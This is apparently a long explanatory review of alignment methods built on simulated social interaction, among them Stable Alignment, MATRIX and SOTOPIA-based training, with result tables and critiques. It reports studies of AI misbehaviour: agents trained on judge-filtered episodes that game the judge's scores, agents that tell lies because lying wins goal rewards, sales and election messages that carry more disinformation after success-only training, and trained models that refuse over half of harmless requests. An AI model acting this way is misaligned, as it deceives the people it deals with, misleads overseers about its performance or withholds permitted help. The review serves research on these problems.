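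The total is J = 1.2 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 1.28. Only the vague excuse adds a penalty, because the model assigns it a slightly higher likelihood than the best answer. The hospital story has the lowest rating but adds no penalty, because the model already assigns it a low enough likelihood.

In the formula, training pushes against a penalized answer with a weight of λ, however low its rating is. A larger rating gap only keeps the penalty in force for longer. Liu and colleagues describe the margin slightly differently, as making the model unlearn lower-rated answers more strongly.

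The value of M therefore matters, but the paper describes it only as a constant. The example command on GitHub sets it to 10, while the one published with the team's trained model on the model-hosting site Hugging Face sets it to 1. It is unclear which value produced the published results.

The paper's pseudocode also differs from its formula. It averages the terms first and removes negative values afterwards, so an answer that the model already avoids can cancel the penalty on one that it prefers. In Jonas's batch, the three terms average about −0.03, and the penalty disappears. Using the ratings as they stand, the same batch gives very different totals:

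| M | J from the formula | J from the pseudocode |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.28 | 1.20 |
| 1 | 2.80 | 1.73 |
| 10 | 19.00 | 7.13 |

With M at 10, the penalty on the hospital story would continue until its loss was 40 points above the best answer's, which practically never happens. The real effect may be milder, because both commands include a separate setting for the rating scale. If the code divides the ratings by seven, an M of 1 is about 0.14 per rating point, close to the value in the example.

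Liu and colleagues found that training too strongly against bad answers made the model's output worse. A high λ, or too many low-rated answers per batch, lowered the alignment ratings and raised the text's perplexity, which measures how improbable the text is under another language model.

*A Common Pitfall of Margin-Based Language Model Alignment* describes the opposite risk. Many alignment losses specify only the difference between a preferred and a rejected answer, so the probability of an unsafe answer can rise even as that difference grows. Stable Alignment is partly protected because J_best directly rewards the best answer, but its loss doesn't separately limit the probability of a bad answer. Suppose training lowers the loss on Jonas's best answer from 1.2 to 0.6, and the loss on the hospital story falls from 2.0 to 1.1 because the two share much of their wording. With M at 0.1, the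 gap of 0.5 is still large enough to avoid a penalty, although the model is now much more likely to write the hospital story.

### Results

Liu and colleagues compared Stable Alignment with other methods, all of which started from the 7B LLaMA and could use the society's data. Besides DPO, these included RRHF, which trains a model to rank answers in the same order as their ratings, and TRLX, an open-source implementation of RLHF. Each model answered 200 questions from the Anthropic dataset that the agents had not discussed, along with an adversarial version of the same questions, and people rated the answers from 1 to 10. The Moral Stories score is the share of cases in which the model favoured the moral action over the immoral one.

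| Model or method | Ordinary questions | Adversarial questions | Moral Stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 5.49 | 2.52 | 0.40 |
| Alpaca with SFT on the society's good answers | 6.31 | 3.49 | 0.47 |
| TRLX | 5.69 | 5.22 | 0.52 |
| DPO | 6.54 | 5.83 | 0.63 |
| RRHF | 6.40 | 6.24 | 0.74 |
| Stable Alignment, imitation only | 6.43 | 6.27 | 0.70 |
| Stable Alignment, imitation and self-critique | 6.56 | 6.59 | 0.72 |
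| Stable Alignment, all three stages | 7.35 | 8.23 | 0.78 |
| ChatGPT, for reference | 7.72 | 8.43 | 0.84 |

The full method also scored highest among the 7B models on the other three benchmarks. Its lead over RRHF ranged from two percentage points on ETHICS, a test of moral judgement, to fifteen on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods.

Online workers who compared pairs of answers judged Stable Alignment's at least as good as ChatGPT's 66% of the time on ordinary questions and 69% of the time on adversarial ones. In a separate survey, 206 Americans rated the models on seven-point scales. They gave Stable Alignment 5.52 for harmlessness, close to ChatGPT's 5.69 and well above the 4.25 for plain SFT. They also rated it more engaging than ChatGPT, 4.68 to 4.15.

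The comparison with plain SFT shows the value of including bad answers in training. Both SFT and the imitation stage teach the model to reproduce the society's good answers, and they score about the same on ordinary questions. On adversarial questions, however, SFT scores 3.49 and the imitation stage scores 6.27. The 2023 preprint suggests that this is because a model trained only on good answers has seen too little misaligned text to resist it.

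The imitation stage alone does about as well as RRHF, so the new loss by itself offers no clear advantage in quality. But Liu and colleagues found that it trained more steadily. They think RRHF's results fluctuated because it has to rank answers with nearly equal ratings.

Most of the method's lead comes from the realignment stage, which adds 0.79 points on ordinary questions and 1.64 on adversarial ones, compared with 0.13 and 0.32 for self-critique. DPO and RRHF have no stage in which the model reads a bad answer and corrects it, and none of the reported experiments uses that data with either method. DPO might have done just as well with the realignment samples, which would mean that the format of the data matters more than the training method.

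### How much of the gain is distillation

Distillation could explain much of this result, because larger commercial models wrote the answers and feedback that the small model learned from. ChatGPT, as the observer, rated the training data. Liu and colleagues partly accept this interpretation, writing that their results seem to echo an earlier finding that small models become much safer when they train on the output of large ones, even if they gain little of the large models' knowledge.

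Their tests on PaLM 2, a family of Google models, fit the explanation that the society's data mainly passed on the behaviour of well-aligned models. Training on the data raised the smaller model's score on ordinary questions from 6.21 to 7.49, but raised the larger model's only from 7.33 to 7.55. But the larger model may have gained less because it had less room to improve.

The model's style also suggests distillation. In one of Liu and colleagues' sample answers, a refusal to help rob a bank, the second sentence begins "As an AI language model, my purpose is to assist". A model is unlikely to learn that phrase from a discussion among simulated neighbours unless one of them already used it. Liu and colleagues do report that their model rarely opens an answer with such a statement, as the stock refusals they criticised often do.

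Liu and colleagues reply by comparing the full society with what they call vanilla distillation, in which no agent has a memory. Alpaca learned faster from the full society's data and ended up better aligned, as measured by the reward model used for TRLX. This suggests that the society added something. But it is unclear from the paper whether the agents without memory still gave each other feedback, so the improvement could come from memory, feedback or both. Scores from a reward model are also weaker evidence than the human ratings used in the main experiments.

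Another of their experiments tests the objection more directly. They trained Alpaca on data from a simulation with only one agent, which had no neighbours to learn from, and evaluated the model on ordinary questions and on RealToxicPrompts, a set of prompts that tend to draw out toxic text.

| Base model and training data | Ordinary questions | RealToxicPrompts (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-1, no simulation data | 5.49 | 10.6 |
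| LLaMA-1, single agent | 7.22 | 11.5 |
| LLaMA-1, full society | 7.35 | 13.7 |
| LLaMA-2, no simulation data | 5.73 | 10.9 |
| LLaMA-2, single agent | 7.26 | 12.2 |
| LLaMA-2, full society | 7.42 | 14.2 |

On ordinary questions, training on the single agent's data produced more than 90% of the improvement that the full society's data did, with both base models. On toxic prompts, it produced only 29% with LLaMA-1 and 39% with LLaMA-2. Distillation from a single model therefore accounts for nearly all the gain on ordinary questions, but most of the gain on toxic prompts depended on the exchanges between agents.

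Even this result does not show that a society is necessary. The single agent received no feedback, so the comparison measures the combined effect of criticism, revision and other agents. Since the neighbours all ran on the same model and received the same rating prompt, one agent that criticised its own drafts might have done as well. Liu and colleagues did not test that, and they did not report how the single-agent version performed on the adversarial questions or on Moral Stories.

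The society could have been passing on the results of ordinary RLHF, because OpenAI trained some of its models with a reward model. Liu and colleagues repeated the simulation using only agents without such training, such as text-davinci-002. Scores barely changed, going from 7.35 to 7.31 on ordinary questions and from 8.21 to 8.22 on adversarial ones, so the agents did not need RLHF. But ChatGPT, which was trained with RLHF, may still have supplied the observers' ratings.

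*Aligning Large Language Models through Synthetic Feedback*, by Kim, Bae and colleagues, describes a way to generate a training signal without large-scale human annotation or distillation from commercial systems such as ChatGPT. They collected answers from ordinary language models of different sizes with different prompts, and trained a reward model on the contrasts between those answers. They then used the reward model to select demonstrations and for reinforcement learning. They report that the resulting model outperformed recent open models. Running SANDBOX on similar ordinary models would have been a stronger test of whether models learn anything from the interaction itself.

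### Human preference data in the simulation

Stable Alignment also relies more on human preference data than its description suggests. The agents' questions all come from Anthropic's dataset of people's conversations with a chatbot and their judgements of its answers. The simulation takes only the questions, not the judgements, but the questions determine what the society talks about. Two of the six benchmarks draw on the same dataset, so Liu and colleagues classify them as in-domain. The other four cover topics that the simulation did not, so the gains on Moral Stories and TruthfulQA are better evidence that the training generalises.

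In the released code, the simulation loads its initial data from a labelled file derived from the Anthropic dataset, and the example command selects a starting condition named "all bad". The agents probably begin with poor answers in memory and improve from there. If so, labels from outside the society determine its starting point.

The published model also had a different starting point from the one in the paper. In the paper, Stable Alignment training began with Alpaca. According to Hugging Face's *Model Card for So(cially)-Good LM*, the released version began with hh-rlhf-sft, a model the team had fine-tuned on the answers that people preferred in Anthropic's dataset. Because the released model learned from human preferences before simulated ones, we cannot tell from its good behaviour what the simulation contributes.

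### An adversarial test in the format of the training data

The most impressive result is the score of 8.23 on adversarial questions, slightly below ChatGPT's 8.43. Liu and colleagues present it as evidence that the model can withstand jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. They built the test by appending a misaligned answer to each ordinary question. A model that just continues the text will tend to go along with the bad answer. Alpaca scored 2.52, below the untuned LLaMA's 3.28, probably because its training had taught it to complete any instruction.

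The realignment samples have the same format, a question followed by a bad answer that the model must correct. The model trained with Stable Alignment had seen thousands of these prompts before the test, so it was familiar with this form of attack even though the test questions were new. The tested versions of DPO and RRHF had no realignment stage. Without that stage, Stable Alignment's score falls to 6.59, slightly above RRHF's 6.24.

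The realignment stage also raised scores on ordinary questions, where no bad answer appears in the prompt, from 0.72 to 0.78 on Moral Stories and from 0.47 to 0.53 on TruthfulQA. Training a model to correct mistakes seems to improve the answers it gives from scratch.

There is less evidence about other kinds of attack. Liu and colleagues published a few of the model's answers to variations on a question about how to rob a bank. In one, the user announces a plan to destroy the alarm system and asks for the next step. In another, the user wants to take the money to help the poor. The model refused both times, and in the second case it suggested volunteering or starting a fundraiser. These examples are too few to show how often the model would refuse, and none of the benchmarks includes an attack that builds up over several turns.

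The simulation also contains only single questions and answers, so the model gets no practice in asking what a person means before deciding whether to help. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the model sometimes gives generic answers. They propose multi-turn conversations to help it identify the intent behind a request instead of refusing anything that looks dangerous. If Jonas asked it how to word a message about Maya's absence, it might refuse before finding out whether she had been ill.

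### Use since 2023

The method appears to have fallen out of use. The project's code last changed in June 2023, according to Ecosyste.ms' *Stable Alignment* page, and its GitHub page still offers only the models from that year. *socially good lm*, a copy of the released model's page, shows 11 downloads in the preceding month. Hugging Face's *Ruibo Liu* profile page lists single-digit downloads for the two models from which the team built the released model. No one outside the team seems to have published a replication in 2025 or 2026, although the team made a large sample of its interaction data public.

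Toolkits for alignment training have adopted simpler methods. AutoAlign (GitHub release notes, 2024) started with SFT, reward modelling, DPO and several automated methods. In January 2025 it added Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and revises its answers according to written principles, and self-rewarding training, in which a model judges its own answers to produce preference data. Neither method needs a simulated society to provide criticism. This is probably one reason few people have returned to SANDBOX, because if the neighbours are copies of one model, a developer can get similar feedback with far fewer calls to it.

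The age of the experiments also limits how far their results apply to current models. Liu and colleagues used a 7B student and teachers from 2022 and 2023, and the smaller gains on the larger PaLM 2 model suggest that a stronger student would learn less from such data. They also assumed that social norms stay fixed, and acknowledged that public models may mostly reflect mainstream values. A new version of the experiment would need agents that differ in more than their numbers, and a control in which a single model criticises and revises its own work.

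The broader idea has outlasted the method. In their 2024 survey, Cao and colleagues wrote that more research was urgently needed on how to use feedback from an environment effectively. *MIMESIS* (2026) takes up a related idea by training simulated users as environments in which other agents can learn. *Self-Alignment of Large Language Models via Monopolylogue-based Social Scene Simulation* (2024) introduced MATRIX, the closest successor to SANDBOX, which replaces the separate agents with one model that plays everyone a request might affect and acts out what would happen to them.

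## Letting one model act out the consequences of its answer

In the simulated exchange about Maya's missed shift, no agent played her manager, so the neighbours could only guess how the manager would react to the lie. *Self-Alignment of Large Language Models via Monopolylogue-based Social Scene Simulation* (Pang, Tang and colleagues, 2024) introduces MATRIX, a method that brings people like the manager into the scene. A monopolylogue is a performance in which one actor plays every character. MATRIX uses a single unaligned model throughout, whereas Stable Alignment took its data from stronger commercial models.

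### How the simulation works

1. The model drafts an answer to a request.
2. It invents up to four characters, each with a name, age, personality and position in society. One of them, the user agent, stands for the person who made the request and follows the draft's advice. The model also creates relevant objects, such as a bank, and describes their state in words.
3. The model breaks the draft into steps, and the user agent carries them out one at a time.
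4. A moderator, played by the same model, checks whether each action makes sense given the events so far. It rejects impossible actions. For each possible one, it records the action with a short critique of the harm it might cause.
5. The moderator decides which characters would notice the action, and only they can react. This allows characters to deceive each other or keep secrets.
6. The scene ends when nobody has anything left to do, when the user agent tries something implausible, or after 12 actions. The moderator summarises the consequences, and the model uses the summary to criticise and rewrite its draft.

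Acting out the consequences is slow. In a timing test with a 7B Mistral model, the ordinary model took 3.5 seconds and the full simulation took 342 seconds. Pang and colleagues therefore used supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to train the model on the revised answers and on records of the simulations. The trained model answered in six seconds without running a simulation.

### From a bank robbery to a critique

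In one published run, the question was how to steal money from a bank. The unaligned model's draft answer listed armed robbery, card skimming, online fraud and terrorist attacks. The model then created a robber with money problems, a bank employee and a policeman as characters.

The robber studied the bank's security and tried to get into the vault. The employee tried to talk the robber out of it, but the robber took the money and fled. The policeman increased patrols and began an investigation. The final critique was that stealing from a bank can endanger lives, cause trauma and losses for staff and customers, and undermine trust in banks. This critique gives the model reasons to replace its instructions with a refusal.

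Some of the intermediate critiques blame the wrong person. The one attached to the employee's attempt to stop the robbery warns of financial loss and emotional distress for customers and staff, and the one after the police investigation warns that innocent people could die. The robbery causes these harms, not the attempts to prevent or solve it. The mistakes hardly matter here because any of the critiques would count against the draft. But if Jonas asked whether to talk Maya out of lying, a critique that blamed him for the consequences of her lie could lead to bad advice.

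### The theoretical case against fixed rules

Pang and colleagues argue that the written principles of Constitutional AI are too abstract for an unaligned model to apply well, and that critiques specific to the request work better. Their theorem compares MATRIX with a method that uses one fixed critique for every request. It concludes that MATRIX is at least as likely to produce an aligned answer, whatever the request, if

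√ξ < 1 − √(1 − e^(−λ)).

Here ξ is the highest success rate that the fixed critique reaches on any request, where success means that the revised answer is harmless and helpful. The value of λ comes from the second of three assumptions:

- **Collective advantage:** revising with all the simulated critiques works at least as well as revising with any one of them.
- **Stable critiques:** the individual critiques are not much worse, on average, than the whole set. A smaller λ means a smaller gap.
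- **Alignment chance:** MATRIX has some chance of producing an aligned answer to every request.

Whether the condition is easy to meet, as the paper says, depends on how good the simulated critiques already are. If each would succeed on its own 90% of the time, the smallest λ that works for any number of critiques is −ln 0.9, or about 0.105, and the theorem applies only if the fixed critique never succeeds more than 47% of the time. If each simulated critique would succeed half the time, the limit for the fixed one drops to 9%.

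The result depends mostly on the collective advantage assumption. The rest of the proof shows only that a long enough simulation will eventually produce one good critique. The assumption then guarantees that the final answer is at least as good as it would have been with that critique alone, however many misleading critiques accompany it, which is close to assuming the conclusion. As evidence for the assumption, Pang and colleagues report that answers based on more than four simulated events won over 70% of comparisons, while answers based on one event won slightly more than 50%. That shows an average benefit, but the theorem requires the assumption to hold for every request.

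The proof also lets the number of events grow without limit and treats them as independent. Real runs stop after 12 actions, and each event depends on earlier ones. Even if the events were independent and each had a 5% chance of producing a good critique, 12 of them would produce at least one only 46% of the time.

### Results

The main experiments used Wizard-Vicuna-Uncensored, an open model without safety training, in versions with 7, 13 and 30 billion parameters. The training requests, about 6,000 harmful and 6,000 helpful, came from Anthropic's preference dataset. Each test used 100 questions from one of four benchmarks. GPT-4 compared pairs of answers for harmlessness, helpfulness and detail, and the researchers alternated the order of the answers to reduce position bias.

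The table shows how often the trained 30B model won and lost against some of its rivals. The remaining comparisons were ties.

| Rival | Anthropic HH | PKU-SafeRLHF | AdvBench | HarmfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained base model | 84–6% | 80–11% | 84–2% | 82–9% |
| Fixed-rule critique and revision | 89–5% | 81–11% | 76–6% | 90–6% |
| Stable Alignment, simplified | 80–4% | 80–7% | 78–13% | 73–13% |
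| RLCD | 66–21% | 62–18% | 44–41% | 50–33% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 65–26% | 64–30% | 74–21% | 58–33% |

The closest competing method, RLCD, has a model answer under contrasting prompts and trains on the resulting preference pairs. It nearly matched MATRIX on AdvBench, a set of openly harmful requests.

The win over Stable Alignment is weaker evidence than it looks. Pang and colleagues collected the ratings from their own base model and then ran SFT on the highest-rated answers, leaving out the contrastive loss and the realignment stage, which produced most of Stable Alignment's lead in the original experiments. The fixed-rule baseline also seems weak. In a separate test on the Anthropic questions without fine-tuning, MATRIX beat this baseline more often (94%) than it beat the base model's unrevised answers (81%), so the fixed rules may have made the answers worse.

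The paper's best-known claim is that a 13B model aligned with human values better than GPT-4. It rests on 875 ratings from 35 volunteers, who each compared answers to 25 questions from a pool of 100 harmful requests in PKU-SafeRLHF. The volunteers read a scoring guide and OpenAI's usage policy, then chose the better of two anonymous answers or declared a tie. They preferred the 13B model's answers to GPT-4's more often than the reverse.

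The way the models refuse may explain much of this. Asked how to burn a car to destroy evidence, GPT-4 declined in one sentence. The trained 30B model, which beat GPT-4 in the human ratings, explained the legal penalties, the pollution and the risk of the fire spreading, and recommended a lawyer. A volunteer could reasonably prefer that answer even though both models refused. The result is therefore evidence about how the models answer openly harmful questions, not about their values in general. Both OpenAI models date from early 2023, so the comparison is also weak evidence about current systems.

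GPT-4's ratings were less favourable to the 13B model, which beat GPT-3.5 Turbo on three benchmarks but tied with it on HarmfulQA, with 47% wins and 47% losses. The paper's conclusion nevertheless claims a win on all four.

### Which parts of the method matter

More characters and more events both made harmless answers more common, and the composition of the training data mattered too. The table below shows general ability on MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation, and how often the 30B model beat the original base model. The last column shows the win rate when the trained model ran a new MATRIX simulation before answering. The win rates appear to leave out ties.

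| Training data | MT-Bench | Wins without simulation | Wins with a new simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.99 | – | 92.0% |
| Harmless answers | 6.50 | 89.3% | 21.4% |
| Harmless and helpful answers | 6.94 | 85.2% | 63.3% |
| Both, plus simulation records | 6.99 | 93.3% | 95.6% |

A model trained only on harmless answers could barely use the simulation any more, perhaps because it refused or had lost the ability to play characters like the robber, which the method requires. Adding the simulation records to the training data restored the model's ability to use the simulation.

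MATRIX improves more when a larger model runs the simulation than when a larger model writes the draft. With a 7B model in both roles, it beat GPT-3.5 Turbo in 41% of comparisons. Using a 30B model only for the draft raised this to 47%, while using it only for the simulation raised it to 61%.

### Whether the simulation can teach a new norm

Pang and colleagues say that MATRIX works by activating knowledge of social norms that the model already has. They argue that the model learned these norms in pretraining, but in fragments that it often fails to apply. Their results with larger simulators fit this account, since a larger model has probably learned more about how people react.

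More direct evidence comes from *Read the Scene, Not the Script* (Wu, Quan and colleagues, 2025). They wrote requests that sound dangerous but are harmless, and others that sound harmless but would cause damage. They then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, on requests that were as harmful or harmless as they sounded. When tested on the mismatched requests, the probe identified the harmful outcomes almost perfectly from the middle layers of Qwen2.5-7B, though the model's answers often didn't reflect this information. The result shows that the model contains information about outcomes that simulation could activate. It doesn't prove that simulation works this way, because a probe can detect information that a model never uses.

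Instructions can also push a model in the wrong direction. In *On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, Liu, Mao and colleagues (2025) repeatedly gave a 7B model general moral instructions while it rewrote toxic text. Toxicity fell and levelled off within about six rounds, and the model's activations moved away from a direction associated with toxicity. Immoral instructions moved the activations towards that direction, even after several rounds of moral instructions. Some of the same researchers argued in *Intrinsic Self-correction for Enhanced Morality* (2024) that models can follow an instruction to improve an answer without recognising what was wrong with it. MATRIX should help by giving the model a specific consequence to respond to, but a better answer alone does not show that the model understood the problem.

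If the activation account is right, MATRIX can't supply a norm that the model lacks. In *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, Huang and Block (2024) argue more generally that a model cannot create information by evaluating and refining its own output. It can only become more likely to produce good answers already within its range. They also find that SFT, which MATRIX uses, depends on the starting model covering those answers well enough.

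Suppose Maya's workplace has an unwritten rule that friends may cover for each other without telling the manager, and nothing like it appears in the model's pretraining data. The simulated colleagues would behave like the colleagues in that data, and the summary would describe a breach of trust where nobody at this workplace would see one. MATRIX would not catch the mistake, because the moderator is the same model and no step compares the scene with what real people did. The error could then enter the training data twice, through the revised answer and the record of the simulation.

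### Later tests of reasoning about consequences

Wu and colleagues also tested whether reasoning about consequences is better training data than ordinary safety reasoning. A larger model wrote both kinds for the same pool of requests, without any role-play. They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on about 4,000 examples and tested it on their mismatched requests.

| Training data | Answered harmful requests that sound harmless | Refused harmless requests that sound dangerous |
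|---|---|---|
| None | 60.6% | 26.0% |
| Answers without reasoning | 14.8% | 68.8% |
| Safety reasoning | 19.5% | 55.0% |
| Reasoning about consequences | 16.7% | 53.2% |

Reasoning about consequences did slightly better than safety reasoning on both measures. But any kind of safety training provided most of the protection, and the model still refused more than half of the harmless requests, about twice as many as before training.

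*InvThink* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) also does without a simulated scene. The model lists possible harms, analyses the consequences and then answers within limits based on that analysis. The paper reports up to 32% less harmfulness than with ordinary prompting, so a plain list might provide much of what MATRIX gets from its characters. Testing this would require comparing a list with a role-played scene on the same model and requests, and no one appears to have published that comparison.

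Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reactive Safety*, simulate effects on society rather than individual characters. Their model projects chains of events that could follow from its advice, estimates how likely and how serious they are, and describes how they would affect groups such as small business owners. It then revises the advice, and the researchers use the revisions for DPO training. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the revised answers beat those from a debate between several agents in 76% of comparisons when a 13B Vicuna model wrote them, and in 61% when GPT-4o-mini did. Sun and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o-mini's better training may already cover such consequences. On AdvBench, however, the advantage was larger with GPT-4o-mini, so the pattern isn't consistent. After DPO training, the model tied with one trained through ordinary self-refinement in 61% of comparisons on AdvBench.

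They also classified the errors in the projected events and found that 71.6% of these errors were causal inconsistencies, like the one in the bank robbery. Accurate predictions don't guarantee a good revision. When a user planning a robbery asked how long to make the getaway driver wait, the model predicted the harm to residents and young people, but its revised answer still recommended keeping the wait as short as possible.

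To test the simulator on a real event, Sun and colleagues described the Volkswagen emissions scandal without names or dates. The model predicted investigations and public outcry, and revised its advice accordingly. But software that detects an emissions test is so closely associated with Volkswagen that the model may have recalled the case rather than predicted the outcome.

Work on social prediction still relies on simulated people. In *Anticipating Social Consequences with Distributional World Models* (2026), a model predicts how other language models will respond to what an agent says, and model judges score outcomes such as trust and consensus. One author checked 400 transcripts by hand, but according to the paper, this check may share the study's assumptions.

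## Training agents through social goals and repeated games

In MATRIX, one model simulates how its advice would affect other people. Training on social goals and repeated games instead has the model take part in the interaction and uses the outcome as the training signal. But the outcome measures success, so this training can reward bad behavior that succeeds.

### Conversations with private goals

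*SOTOPIA* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) introduced the environment that much of this research uses. It has 90 scenarios and 40 characters, and each character has a job, a personality, values and a secret. GPT-4 wrote the scenarios, using entries from earlier datasets such as Social Chemistry 101 as inspiration, and the researchers corrected them by hand.

In one scenario, a man is selling an antique chair on his patio for $100. The buyer's goal is to pay $80 and the seller's is to get $90. Each agent is given only its own goal, and the characters' relationship determines what other information it gets. Friends can see each other's profiles except for the secrets, while strangers see nothing of each other's profiles. Keeping the goals private matters because a single model given both would immediately detect that no price satisfies them. On each turn, an agent can speak, gesture, act, stay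 silent or leave, and the interaction lasts at most 20 turns.

Afterwards a judge scores each agent on seven dimensions:

| Dimension | Range | What the judge assesses |
|---|---|---|
| Goal completion | 0 to 10 | How far the agent reached its private goal |
| Believability | 0 to 10 | Whether it behaved naturally and in character |
| Knowledge | 0 to 10 | Whether it learned something new and important |
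| Secret | −10 to 0 | Whether it kept what it wanted to hide |
| Relationship | −5 to 5 | Whether the relationship improved or got worse |
| Social rules | −10 to 0 | Whether it broke norms or laws |
| Financial and material benefits | −5 to 5 | What it gained or lost |

Zhou and colleagues give no positive scores for keeping secrets or following social rules because they treat both as the baseline. The overall score is the average of all seven scores.

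The judge is usually GPT-4. Zhou and colleagues compared its scores with people's on 200 episodes and concluded that it could replace human judges on some dimensions, especially goal completion, finances and relationships. It is weak on social rules, the dimension closest to moral conduct, where its scores had a correlation of only 0.33 with people's. For secrets, the correlation was 0.22.

### Copying an expert, then reinforcing success

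Wang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *SOTOPIA-π*, turned the environment into a training method for Mistral-7B, a small open model. For each round of training, GPT-4 wrote 100 new tasks around keywords from Social Chemistry 101 and two similar datasets, and ten pairs of characters attempted each task. The training had two steps:

1. **Behaviour cloning.** Two GPT-4 agents play the characters. GPT-4 also rates how well each character reached its goal, and Mistral learns by SFT to reproduce the turns of the successful ones.
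2. **Self-reinforcement.** The trained Mistral model plays both characters. GPT-4 rates these episodes too, and the model trains on its own best performances.

Only goal completion decided which episodes entered the training data. The other six dimensions played no part in the selection.

Wang and colleagues then tested the models in conversation with GPT-3.5. They also ran MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge in 57 subjects, and a safety scenario in which the agent's character wants to injure someone he dislikes. The injury column shows how often the agent said it intended to injure him.

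| Agent | Goal score, all 90 tasks | MMLU | Intention to injure | Toxic words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, untrained | 5.07 | 49.21 | 100% | 3.6 |
| Self-reinforcement only | 5.83 | 43.46 | 100% | 5.5 |
| Behaviour cloning only | 7.27 | 47.48 | 100% | 7.5 |
| Both steps | 7.62 | 48.57 | 44% | 0.9 |
| GPT-4 | 7.62 | – | 44% | 0.3 |

Most of the improvement in goal completion came from copying GPT-4, so this is again largely distillation. Self-reinforcement added a little more, and it helped even without an expert to copy. The full procedure barely reduced general ability, although self-reinforcement alone lowered the MMLU score by nearly six points.

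The safety result surprised Wang and colleagues, who had done nothing to make the model safer. The evidence is thin because they labelled only nine conversations per model in a single scenario, so 44% means four out of nine. Either training step alone left the rate at 100% and made the language more toxic. The improvement is also odd because the character's goal was to hurt somebody, and training a model to reach its goals might have made it pursue this one harder. GPT-4's restraint is not an obvious explanation, because behaviour cloning alone did not pass it on.

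When the agents played a second character, who tries to prevent the violence, the fully trained model proposed an average of 2.9 alternatives to it per conversation, compared with 1.2 for GPT-4.

### How the judge came to overrate the trained agents

On the 14 hardest tasks, GPT-4 gave the fully trained model 5.71 for goal completion, nearly the same as the 5.89 it gave GPT-4 agents. Human raters gave them 4.29 and 5.25, respectively. Compared with human raters, GPT-4 overrated the trained model by 1.42 points and the GPT-4 agents by 0.64.

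Filtering training episodes by a judge's scores can produce this pattern, and not only in social tasks. Suppose GPT-4 tends to believe an agent who announces that everyone is happy with the deal. Some episodes with that announcement will pass the filter even though the agent missed its goal. After training on them, the model makes the announcement more often and gets higher test scores from the same judge. This is reward hacking in which the filter takes the place of a reward model.

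### Rewarding single utterances

A score for a whole conversation doesn't show which remarks contributed to it. In *Sotopia-RL*, Yu, Qi and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o read each finished conversation and assign every utterance a share of the credit between 0 and 1. They multiplied that share by the episode's score to get the utterance's reward. If the chair's buyer scores 8 for her goal, an offer to collect the chair today with a share of 0.9 gets a reward of 7.2, and a greeting with a share of 0.1 gets 0.8. The researchers calculated similar rewards for relationship and knowledge, put all three on a common scale and averaged them.

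They trained a reward model to predict this average from the conversation up to that point, because how the conversation will end isn't yet known during reinforcement learning. Both the reward model and the agent started from Qwen2.5-7B. The agent beat behaviour cloning only when credit was assigned using the whole conversation. Its goal score on hard tasks was then 7.81, compared with 6.76 for behaviour cloning and 6.69 when credit was based only on the preceding turns.

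In a separate test with GPT-4o as the conversation partner, the agent scored 7.17 on the hard tasks and GPT-4o itself scored 6.97. Yu and colleagues take this as proof that the method goes beyond distillation, since a distilled model could at best match its teacher. On the full set of tasks, the agent scored 8.31, slightly below Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 8.42.

They also argue that the agent did not hack its reward. The improvement held with five different partner models and five different model judges, and people agreed that the agent had become better at reaching its goals. But the size of the improvement depends heavily on who is scoring:

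| Training | GPT-4o's score | People's score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOTOPIA-π | 6.84 | 5.41 | 1.43 |
| Reward for the goal only | 7.21 | 5.80 | 1.41 |
| Reward for goal, relationship and knowledge | 7.81 | 5.89 | 1.92 |

Adding relationship and knowledge to the reward raised the ratings GPT-4o gave by 0.60 and the ratings people gave by 0.09, so most of the gain appeared only in the model's ratings. Five model judges agreed, but that could be because they all favour warm, inquisitive conversation. In the method's favour, the correlation between GPT-4o's ratings and people's rose from 0.67 to 0.87, so GPT-4o distinguished better conversations from worse ones more accurately, even though it rated them too highly.

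An earlier agent did better on the hard tasks. In *Adaptive Social Learning via Mode Policy Optimization for Language Agents* (2025), Yu and colleagues train an agent to reason before it speaks. They report a goal score of 7.50, with the agent using more than 640 tokens per utterance. They also note that several earlier methods had been validated only on SOTOPIA. Researchers in this area have therefore had few chances to discover a weakness in that test.

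One weakness of the standard environment is that characters start each episode with no shared past. An agent that breaks a promise never meets the person again, so it can't be penalised through a loss of trust. *LIFELONG SOTOPIA* (2025) linked many episodes together to give the characters a shared past. Goal completion declined over time for models with a simple memory, while people continued to do well.

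### When a lie is the best move

Suppose an agent plays Jonas, whose private goal is to get Maya's manager to excuse the missed shift. The lie about the hospital works, and the judge gives it 9 for the goal and −3 for social rules. An honest apology gets 5 and 0. If the other dimensions are equal, the lie has the higher total, 6 to 5. Its advantage would be larger under SOTOPIA-π, which selects on the goal score alone. Sotopia-RL's final reward also leaves out social rules. Yu and colleagues observe that a misleading claim can get a better outcome in a negotiation, and give this as one reason social success is hard to reward.

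El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, measured the effects of training models only for success. They had two models with 8 billion parameters write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. GPT-4o-mini played twenty people with different biographies, who compared two messages at a time. One method trained the model on the message that the majority preferred, and the other also trained it to predict each person's thoughts about the two messages.

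The table shows the percentage of messages in which GPT-4o detected misconduct before and after training with the second method.

| Behaviour | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Misrepresenting a product | 0.91 → 1.27 | 2.28 → 2.60 |
| Populist rhetoric in elections | 26.69 → 29.87 | 23.02 → 24.97 |
| Disinformation in elections | 5.70 → 7.23 | 5.08 → 6.41 |
| Encouraging unsafe behaviour on social media | 1.60 → 1.86 | 0.98 → 1.37 |
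| Disinformation on social media | 1.66 → 4.79 | 7.78 → 5.53 |

Nine of the ten rates rose, even though the models were instructed to stay truthful. The exception was Llama's rate of disinformation on social media, which fell. The largest relative increase was 189%, for Qwen's disinformation on social media, but most messages still did not contain the fault being measured.

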